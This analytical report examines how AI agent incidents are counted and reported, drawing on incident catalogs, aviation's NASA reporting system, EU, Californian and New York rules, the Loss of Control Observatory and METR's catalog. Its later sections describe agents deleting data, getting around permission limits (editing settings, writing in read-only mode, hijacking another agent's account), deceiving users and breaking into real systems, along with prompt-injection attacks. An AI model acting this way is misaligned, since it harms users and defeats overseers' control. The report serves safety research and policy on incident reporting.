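Wang and colleagues compiled a catalog of incidents in November 2026 as source material for ROGUE-AI, their project to reproduce agent incidents in simulation. AI agents searched in six rounds and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents then compared each one with the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own investigation. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. Seven remained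 unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two came from a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster attributed to human error after investigating. A forecaster who took dates and causes directly from the news would have to expect many such mistakes.

In each of the 199 incidents that the researchers selected as suitable for reconstruction, an action that the agent chose had caused the harm. They excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, which is reasonable for a study of how agents go wrong, but it means the catalog would not show even a steep rise in attackers' use of their own agents. The only attacks it includes are those on other people's agents, for example by prompt injection.

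Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the most common harm among the 72 was data loss, with 32 cases, followed by data disclosure and escapes from containment, with ten each. Another 89 incidents were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of these demonstrations but only two of the 72 cases of real harm.

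One explanation is that criminals had made little use of prompt injection. Another is that their victims had not noticed, since a copied password, unlike a deleted database, may never be discovered. The figure of 62 in 72 therefore covers only harm that somebody noticed and published, and probably understates the attackers' share of all harm. It also depends on difficult judgments. When another model labelled the 72 cases again without seeing the original labels, it disagreed in six about whether there had been an attacker, which is a lot given that the original labels identify only ten attacks.

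The next table converts the yearly counts given earlier to monthly rates, because the figures for 2026 cover only ten months.

| | 2025 | Per month | January to October 2026 | Per month | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 13 | 1.1 | 77 | 7.7 | 7.1 times |
| Attacker | 50 | 4.2 | 59 | 5.9 | 1.4 times |

### What could produce a sevenfold rise

The number of incidents in a catalog depends on more than how often agents fail. It can be written as a product of four quantities:

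incidents found = tasks × failure rate × share published × share found

Here "tasks" means the number of tasks people give to agents, which is one measure of exposure. The failure rate is the chance that a task ends in harm. The last two factors are the share of harmful events that somebody describes publicly and the share of those descriptions that the catalog's compilers find.

Suppose that in an average month of 2025 people gave agents a million tasks, and one in 10,000 ended in harm. If victims published 5% of those 100 harmful events and searchers found 20% of the published ones, the catalog would gain one incident a month. Suppose also that in 2026 the failure rate stays the same, but people give agents three million tasks a month, victims publish 10% of the harmful events, and searchers find 24% of the published ones. The catalog would then gain 7.2 incidents a month. If use had instead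 grown tenfold and the shares published and found had not changed, a sevenfold rise in monthly incidents would mean that the rate of harm per task had fallen by about 30%.

These numbers are invented, but each change is plausible. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention even as they fall as a share of all AI news. Developers have also begun to publish reports of their own accidents. Of the catalog's 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 involved real harm, and nearly all of the other 28 came from developers' evaluations of their own models. A company that starts to review and publish its test failures can add several incidents at once, as Anthropic did with the three break-ins it disclosed in July.

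In the AI Incident Database, a change in what editors search for can change which incidents are recorded. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026. After seeing reports of faked media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the new records concern that country. Only 11 of the 148 fall into the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which includes both an assistant that tried to delete its user's emails and a ransomware operator. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. If an editor had spent the same weeks searching for agent accidents, the database would have appeared to show a surge in them. Wang and colleagues searched for both years in one project, so a change of method is less likely to explain the rise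 in their data, although older reports may be harder to find.

Incidents with an attacker grew only 1.4 times, but their slower growth does not show that agents became more accident-prone. More use and more publicity might be expected to increase attacks as well as accidents, but 88 of the 109 incidents with an attacker are researchers' demonstrations. Their number depends on how many researchers look for flaws and how many results they publish, so it could stay almost level while the use of agents grew rapidly. For the same reason, the slower growth does not show that criminals were losing interest.

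Agents most likely caused more accidents in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because people used them more and gave them more access. The catalog can't show how much of the rise those changes explain. Developers could estimate this better because they know roughly how many tasks their agents perform, but they would still have to choose a suitable measure of exposure. In a hypothetical example, people run ten million agent sessions in January, 1% of which can reach a live database, and agents accidentally delete ten databases. In June, people run 20 million sessions, 5% of which can reach a live database, and agents accidentally delete 100. Deletions per session have risen fivefold, but the rate among sessions that could reach a live database is one in 10,000 in both months.

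A hijacker in this example now has ten times as many sessions through which to reach a live database, even though the agents are no more careless than before. A rising count can therefore be a warning sign of more damaging hijackings, if the rise comes from wider access and not from more interest among reporters.

### Damage to users' files

Lists that rely on the news miss much of the damage that affects only one person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated methods of attack and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. This search for one kind of damage found more than twice as many harmful incidents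 as the 72 in Wang and colleagues' catalog, although the dates and definitions differ.

The researchers analysed the effects of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks together, leaving out cases where the relevant detail was unknown. In 44% the agent wrote to files wrongly, for example by replacing working code with empty placeholders. In 39% it deleted files, and in 17% it leaked secrets such as passwords. The leaks are probably the most relevant to theft, since a stolen password is worth money and a stranger's overwritten code usually isn't. But combining accidents with attacks also distorts the figure for leaks the most. Cases where the affected user never noticed the harm were typically silent thefts of passwords or keys reported by security researchers, so leaks may well make up less than 17% of true accidents.

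In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets. Coding agents commonly run with all of their user's privileges, and anyone who hijacked one would have them too. The scope of the accidents is therefore better evidence about misuse than their number.

The damage was permanent in 40% of cases, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Users could recover easily in 31% and with substantial effort in the other 29%. Sabotage would probably cause permanent damage more often because, unlike most agents that delete a folder by mistake, a saboteur has a reason to look for the backup and destroy it too.

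Zhong and colleagues also sorted all 290 reports by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. The model contributed in 168, most often by taking an action that didn't match what the user wanted. The harness, which is the program that carries out the model's requests, contributed in 218. In 77 reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools did not apply to ordinary system commands, so the agent could still use those commands to take forbidden actions. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21. Weaknesses in the harness matter more for forecasting misuse than the model's misunderstandings, because a hijacker can exploit a missing restriction on purpose.

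### Does harm depend on how capable the model is?

Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found only a weak link between harm and model capability. If that held for agents, forecasters might learn something from accident records that capability tests would miss. But the evidence is weaker than Hoffmann's phrase "correlates only weakly" suggests, because the study did not score each system's capability and compare the scores with the harm. It first used more than 200 incidents to identify six ways in which AI causes harm, then sorted a random sample of another 200 to check that the categories still applied. In 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, the AI system had made an error, malfunctioned or produced biased results.

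The conclusion about capability comes from the many cases in which single-purpose systems did serious harm. The database contains at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allotted home care to disabled people made errors affecting more than 19% of the program's beneficiaries. Neither kind of system is highly capable by the standards of a modern language model.

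Such cases prove that a system doesn't need to be capable to be harmful. They don't show that capability makes little difference, because the comparison doesn't account for how often each type of system is used. If simple systems caused 1,000 incidents in a billion uses and capable agents caused 100 in ten million, the agents would cause ten times as many incidents per use. Hoffmann also cautions that the database depends on journalism and overrepresents attention-grabbing events, so even the share of incidents involving each type of system is uncertain.

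Hoffmann argues more broadly that harm depends more on how people design, test and deploy AI than on how powerful it is. This fits the agent accidents well. It applies less well to misuse by attacker-operated agents, because a more capable model may make it much easier for an outsider to break into a system.

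## How near misses are reported

Incident databases contain few near misses. When a permission check stops an agent from deleting a live database, usually only the user and the companies whose software was involved know about it, and they gain little by telling anyone. American aviation set up a system to collect reports of near misses in the 1970s, and people designing reporting systems for AI often cite it as a model. So far, though, laws on AI mostly require reports of serious harm.

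### One report through the aviation system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

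The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a voluntary reporting program and promised not to use reports against the people who filed them. Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and Reynard later became its director.

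Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Accascina was flying over California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. The controller had said to "remain clear" of some restricted airspace, but Accascina understood that the plane was cleared to enter and briefly clipped a corner of it. Nobody was hurt. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* set out how the system handles a report like this:

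1. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else can also file.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached. Accascina's report described neither.
3. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it reveals an urgent hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
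4. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up details.
5. NASA cuts off the strip with the pilot's name and address, stamps it with the date and returns it. The pilot now has proof of filing, and NASA keeps no copy.
6. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, combine reports of the same event and label the record by type. NASA then destroys the original.

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection for pilots who report. Use immunity means that the FAA cannot use the report as evidence in an enforcement case. Transactional immunity means that the pilot escapes punishment for the event itself, even if the FAA learns of it another way. It applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years and must file the report within ten days.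 The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate. Reynard thinks a reporting system could succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

NASA selects only some reports for full analysis and inclusion in its public database. It also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter. By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

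### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Two million reports are not enough to work out how often pilots misunderstand a clearance, because nobody knows what share of these events people report. According to FAA guidance, people generally should not use the database to determine distributions or trends. Some potential reporters have never heard of the system, and willingness to report varies considerably between groups. A pilot who has broken a rule also has an extra reason to file. NASA does not check the details in the reports, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

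Suppose airline pilots misunderstand clearances 1,000 times a year and report 40% of the cases, while private pilots misunderstand them 4,000 times and report 5%. NASA would receive 400 reports from airline pilots and 200 from private pilots. Airline pilots would appear to make the mistake twice as often as private pilots, although they actually make it a quarter as often.

Trends in the number of reports are no more reliable. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. When the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, a drop that could be mistaken for a sudden improvement in safety. Reports had nearly recovered by 2023.

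The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) describes probability sampling, in which chance determines who is included, as necessary for statistically valid conclusions about a whole population. Voluntary reporters select themselves, so their reports can't be used to reliably estimate how often a hazard occurs. The reports can still reveal a hazard that nobody had noticed and explain how it arises, which is what NASA mainly uses them for. A similar system for AI agents could reveal a new way for an agent to get from a test folder into a live database, but not how often agents do this.

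### What the AI rules require

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. New York's governor signed a similar law the following month.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, to report any serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk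 systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which might well cover break-ins like those of July 2026. They do not have to report a near miss on its own, but a report on a serious incident should include any data on near misses that seem related.

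California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

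New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have counted some harmless events as reportable incidents, such as a model acting without a user's request, if they were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 largely replaced that definition with California's, which excludes most near misses.

The only reporting system designed for agents is a draft. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which its *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents as a request for comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors and names NASA's system as an example to follow. According to Axios' *Tech companies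 propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident even if they believed the agent was in a simulation. This would cover the accidents during offensive tests that prompted the proposal.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Evidence | Harmless near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulator | Keep logs for at least six months; don't alter the system in ways that could hinder an investigation before telling the regulator | Not required |
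| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Keep incident records for at least five years | Only if connected with a serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Report the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description; no specific rule on keeping logs | Only certain deception by a model |
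| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access to a third party's system, a breach of confidential information, or continued probing after the operator suspects it is unauthorised | 4 business days | SAFE, with earlier notice to affected organisations | Keep prompts, records of the agent's actions, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials | Some required |

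None of the three laws would normally require anyone to report the small shop's lost orders, let alone a near miss in which the live database rejected the command. The EU's rules don't usually classify a coding assistant as high-risk, and the shop's loss is far below California's threshold. SAFE's main triggers don't clearly cover the loss, because the database belonged to the agent's own operator, not a third party. Yet data loss was the most common real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalog.

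SAFE would be more useful for break-ins, which are also better evidence of what an attacker could do with an agent. Its list of evidence includes the agent's permissions and tool calls, which public sources seldom give, so even a few dozen complete reports would add new information.

### Combining compulsory and voluntary reports

Wei and Heim's study, which first appeared in November 2025, compares reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each reporting system by seven features, which the next table shows for NASA's system and two of the AI arrangements.

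| Feature | NASA's system | California, SB 53 | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone, to NASA | Developers and the public, to a state office | Members, to SAFE |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security | Mainly security |
| How far the danger had gone | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm | Actual harm and some near misses |
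| Compulsory or voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers | Voluntary to join, with duties for members |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it returns the strip | The state | SAFE |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, newsletter and public database | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Recommendations and some public reports |

Wei and Heim found that a single system seldom serves both learning and accountability. People hide their mistakes from an organisation that might fine them, but a regulator that never fines anyone can't hold companies responsible. They therefore suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal.

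Compulsory reporting works best for severe harm, which is harder to hide and easier to define. Wei and Heim cite research that found complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average after American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole then had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

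Near misses are harder to define in law than accidents, and much more numerous. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A law requiring a report each time a permission check blocked an agent's command would produce a vast number of reports, most of them trivial. Reynard adds that compulsory reports can be superficial because people are filling in blanks, whereas people who report voluntarily usually want the problem fixed. Wei and Heim also argue that reducing near misses can reduce harm, but this depends on the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and accidents have the same causes, and the evidence for it is mixed.

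Aviation uses both compulsory and voluntary reporting. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* requires an aircraft's operator to notify accident investigators immediately of any accident and of certain other events, such as a fire in flight. NASA's voluntary system collects reports of less serious events. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a similar combination for AI, with compulsory reports going to an independent body. Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wants developers and deployers to have incentives to share near misses through a confidential system like aviation's.

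There is a good case for using both mandatory and voluntary reports in forecasting. If a law required reports of every deletion above some fixed size, analysts would have a fairly stable series of serious accidents. Voluntary reports could then explain how such deletions happen and which safeguards stop them. To calculate an accident rate, analysts would still need to know how much agents were used. Wei and Heim's study excludes incidents in which an outsider compromises an AI system, so its lessons apply more directly to accidents than to hijackings.

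### Would companies report without legal protection?

SAFE promises confidentiality but has no safe harbor, a rule that would shield companies from legal consequences for what they disclose. TinyFish, a software vendor, quotes the draft in its newsletter: "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A victim's lawyer could therefore demand the logs that a member kept for SAFE. Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. They cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected reports from disclosure in court.

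The alliance is relying on cybersecurity companies already sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But he said this only a week after publication, and Nvidia had helped write the draft. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were responsible for the recent break-ins, did not belong to the alliance. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that OpenAI has since published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents. These disclosures are valuable, but nobody can safely compare companies' accidents when each company decides what to disclose and when.

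Legal protection may not be enough to get companies to report near misses either. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railways, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. Aviation's system may have succeeded partly because others can see what pilots do. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Flores observes that air traffic controllers can see events that nobody reports, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteered. Immunity is therefore more valuable to a pilot, who may be caught anyway, than to an AI company whose near misses are visible only in its own logs. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's break-ins.

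Lawmakers might accept something narrower, such as use immunity for reports of near misses alone. Nobody has suffered a loss in a near miss, so the protection would not immediately deprive a victim of compensation, and regulators could still act on evidence from other sources. But it could weaken a later victim's case. Suppose a company reports in March that its agent nearly deleted a customer's records, does nothing, and in June the agent deletes another customer's records. The March report would be excellent evidence of negligence, but the second customer couldn't use it. Losing that evidence may be acceptable in exchange for learning about the danger in March, but only if someone receives the report and makes sure that the company acts on it.

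### Could published reports teach attackers?

A pilot who reads about Accascina's misheard clearance may learn to listen more carefully, and the account is of little use to criminals. An account of how an agent got into a live database, however, could help attackers as well as defenders. Wei and Heim say that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks, while sharing details of safety hazards is critical to learning. An agent accident can involve both a weakness and a hazard, since a hijacker may be able to exploit the same missing restriction that allowed the accident.

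One answer is to delay publication until the company has fixed the fault, but SAFE's draft timetable doesn't guarantee this. Members would publish a preliminary report within 30 days when appropriate but would have 90 days to provide an update on repairs, so a description could appear two months before anyone outside knew whether the fault still existed. The draft does allow members to withhold information for security reasons. Delay also works better for faults that companies can fix. Wei and Heim note that companies can often patch security flaws, but that changing how a model behaves may be harder. If no fix is likely, a delay leaves other users exposed without making later publication safer.

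Another answer is to remove identifying details, as NASA does. But NASA's method protects the person who reported, and the main concern here is protecting future victims. Leaving the product's name out of a report keeps its users from learning that they are at risk, while including it shows attackers where to look. Even if the name were left out, readers could often guess which company was involved, because so few develop the leading models.

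Removing the method would probably be more effective. A public record could give the month, the agent's permissions, the safeguard that failed or held, and whether anyone could undo the damage, without describing the commands or the specific flaw. That would cover most of what a forecaster needs and leave little for an attacker to copy. The Linux Foundation says SAFE might also publish reusable tests. These would need more care, because a test that makes an agent repeat a dangerous failure could also show an attacker how to cause it.

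Companies have an incentive to exaggerate the danger of publication, since a security risk is a more respectable reason for secrecy than embarrassment. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public, with narrow, documented exceptions that expire and that someone else can review. The company could correct errors and point out specific risks, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe.

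Publishing an accident can also cause the attack it seems to predict. If a company describes an accident in June and a criminal does the same thing in July, the criminal may have got the idea from the report. An organisation could check for this effect by comparing published accidents with similar confidential ones to see whether attackers repeated the published ones sooner. It would need to hold both sets of reports, as SAFE might.

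## What user posts and developers' logs show

Companies rarely report near misses, but users' posts and developers' logs still provide some evidence of them. Users post screenshots when an agent does something alarming. These posts appear quickly and in large numbers, but they don't show how many sessions agents ran in total. Developers can count every session in their logs, including those where nothing went wrong. However, outsiders seldom see these logs, and the two best-known log reviews of 2026 cover agents that testers had told to attack.

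### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory is a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method. The researchers look for scheming, by which they mean that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their evidence is transcripts of conversations and of agents' commands, which people share on X (formerly Twitter), mostly as screenshots. They narrowed the posts down in four steps:

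1. Software collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation. There were 3,391,950.
2. A cheap language model threw out posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep any doubtful case. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence out of 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
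4. Software merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, and people checked 14 events that had gone viral. The result was 698 incidents.

People read only a small part of this material. To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint ratings was slightly higher, at 0.77. That is reassuring, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 200 of the posts that Opus 4.6 scored in the main study qualified. When real cases are that rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in every 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be false.

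Most of the incidents are also borderline. Of the 698, 516 scored 5, meaning the evidence was clear but partial, minor in scope or open to some doubt. Only one scored 8, for an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code, and none scored 9.

Screenshots can be faked, and the scoring instructions try to filter out jokes, scams and promotions. Several of the published examples also include an agent's admission that it knowingly broke a rule, but a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation that may not be true. Anthropic later wrote of its own break-ins that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on the models' statements.

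The Observatory's definition is both too narrow and too broad for forecasting misuse. Opus 4.6 had instructions to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors and score them below 5. This would probably exclude the small shop's assistant, which mistook the live database for a test one, even though its deletion is the kind of accident a forecaster wants to know about. The definition would include an agent that lied about having fixed a bug, but such a lie is of little use to a criminal. In at least one case, someone had manipulated an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency treasury, so it wasn't an accident.

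In the most relevant incidents, an agent got around a restriction. One agent built on Google's Gemini edited a settings file to give itself permission to change code. OpenAI's Codex, running in a read-only mode, noted the restriction in its reasoning and wrote a file anyway. Another agent lost access to a chat service and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. Someone who hijacked any of these agents could use the same gaps, so a monthly count of such cases would be a better warning than the total number of incidents.

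### What the comparison with other posts controls for

The Observatory found that monthly incidents rose almost fivefold in four months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this increase with two measures of how much people were talking about AI going wrong.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
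| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The comparison addresses some innocent explanations for the increase. If X had become busier, its users had become more interested in AI misbehaviour, or its search had returned more posts, all three rows should have grown at roughly the same pace. Instead, the share of screened posts that contained a credible incident rose from 0.21% to 0.61%. Opus 4.6 scored the posts from every month, so the standard of judgment did not change. The average rose from 2 incidents a day to 10, far too large an increase to be a random fluctuation.

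But neither baseline measures how much people were using agents. People can post about scheming without ever having used an agent, but they need one to post a transcript of it deleting their files. After allowing for the growth in discussion, incidents rose about 2.9-fold (4.9 ÷ 1.7). If X's users gave agents three times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, that would account for the rest of the increase even if agents were no more likely to misbehave. Growth on that scale is quite possible, since several of the examples involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, in the middle of the study.

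The baselines also don't account for changes in the quality of posts. In October, a user might have complained about an agent with a picture of a burning server. By February, the same user might have attached the agent's commands, having seen other people's screenshots attract attention. The first post would score below 5 and the second above 5, even if the two agents had done the same thing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise may reflect a change in how models behave, more use of agents, or more reporting of good evidence.

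### The series since March 2026

In August, the Observatory announced that it had counted a record number of incidents in July. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports 306, up 94% from June, which implies a June count of about 158. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) and other coverage also report that there were more than 300 and that the number had nearly doubled.

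The near doubling in July only returned incidents to their earlier rate. July's 306 incidents are about ten a day, the same as in the last month of the original study, so the count must have dropped by around half between March and June. A forecast made in March by extending the growth since October would have put July at about 2,000 incidents, more than six times the actual count. (July can still be a record for a calendar month, since the 319 incidents in the study's last month fell partly in February and partly in March.)

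The cause of the rise in July is uncertain. More capable models, heavier use or publicity could explain it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July, and users who had read about runaway agents may have been more likely to post about their own. Sources also disagree about the total. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 alone, while Daily News gives a total of 1,664 tracked by August, which would include the last months of 2025.

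News coverage of incident counts like these can itself be counted as an incident. The OECD's automated monitor logged news of the July figures this way, and its AI-generated explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, however, found that most harms in their own data were limited or easy to reverse.

Even so, posts can reveal incidents faster than any other public source. A database may take weeks to add an incident, and the EU's rules allow companies up to 15 days to report one, but software can find a post within minutes. That speed could matter if a new kind of accident were spreading. The Observatory doesn't regard posts as enough, and according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), it wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves.

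### METR's catalog of agents that overstepped

METR's catalog covers much the same kind of behaviour. It has only 44 cases but gives more detail about each. METR found 18 while testing models that developers had shared with it. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Companies supplied the other two anonymously.

METR grades each incident on two scales: overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, defined by the oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each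 tier. It ranks overreach by how difficult it would be for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

Agents appear to have hidden things from users more often than from monitoring systems. In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

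The deception scale is less useful than the overreach scale for forecasting misuse. METR scores how well an agent hid its actions from its own user, but a criminal's agent would have to hide them from the victim.

The catalog can't be used to measure how common these incidents are. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes with its models, and 13 of those concern a single model, Mythos Preview. This may reflect Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. METR also warns that much worse incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

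### One run in 23,500 and one run in 12

Logs seem to provide a known number of attempts, which posts and catalogs lack. Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six attacked the same company and were counted as one incident.

Days later, AISI published its own figures in an *Incident Report* on a challenge it had run 122 times, using seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, or about one in 12, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer.

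The test conditions at AISI and Anthropic were too different for a meaningful comparison of how often agents misbehaved, although by these figures the rate was almost 2,000 times as high in AISI's test.

| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, even if it failed |
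| Tasks | Many different cybersecurity tests | One difficult challenge |
| Internet access in the affected runs | Open by mistake; the models' instructions said there was none | Open on purpose, so that agents could download tools |
| Misuse filters in the affected runs | Off | Off |
| How the reviewers searched | An AI agent searched the transcripts | Software scanned every run, and experts analysed them |

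The most important difference between the two counts may be what each included. AISI's most serious attempts failed, so its count of ten runs might fall to very few or none under Anthropic's rule, which excludes failed attempts. Anthropic's count of six would presumably rise if it included them.

AISI's task also gave agents more reason to overstep, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the intended scope. AISI had not prohibited the agents from using the internet against real people, because it had not previously thought such an instruction necessary. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behavior, since some agents overstepped even with correct instructions.

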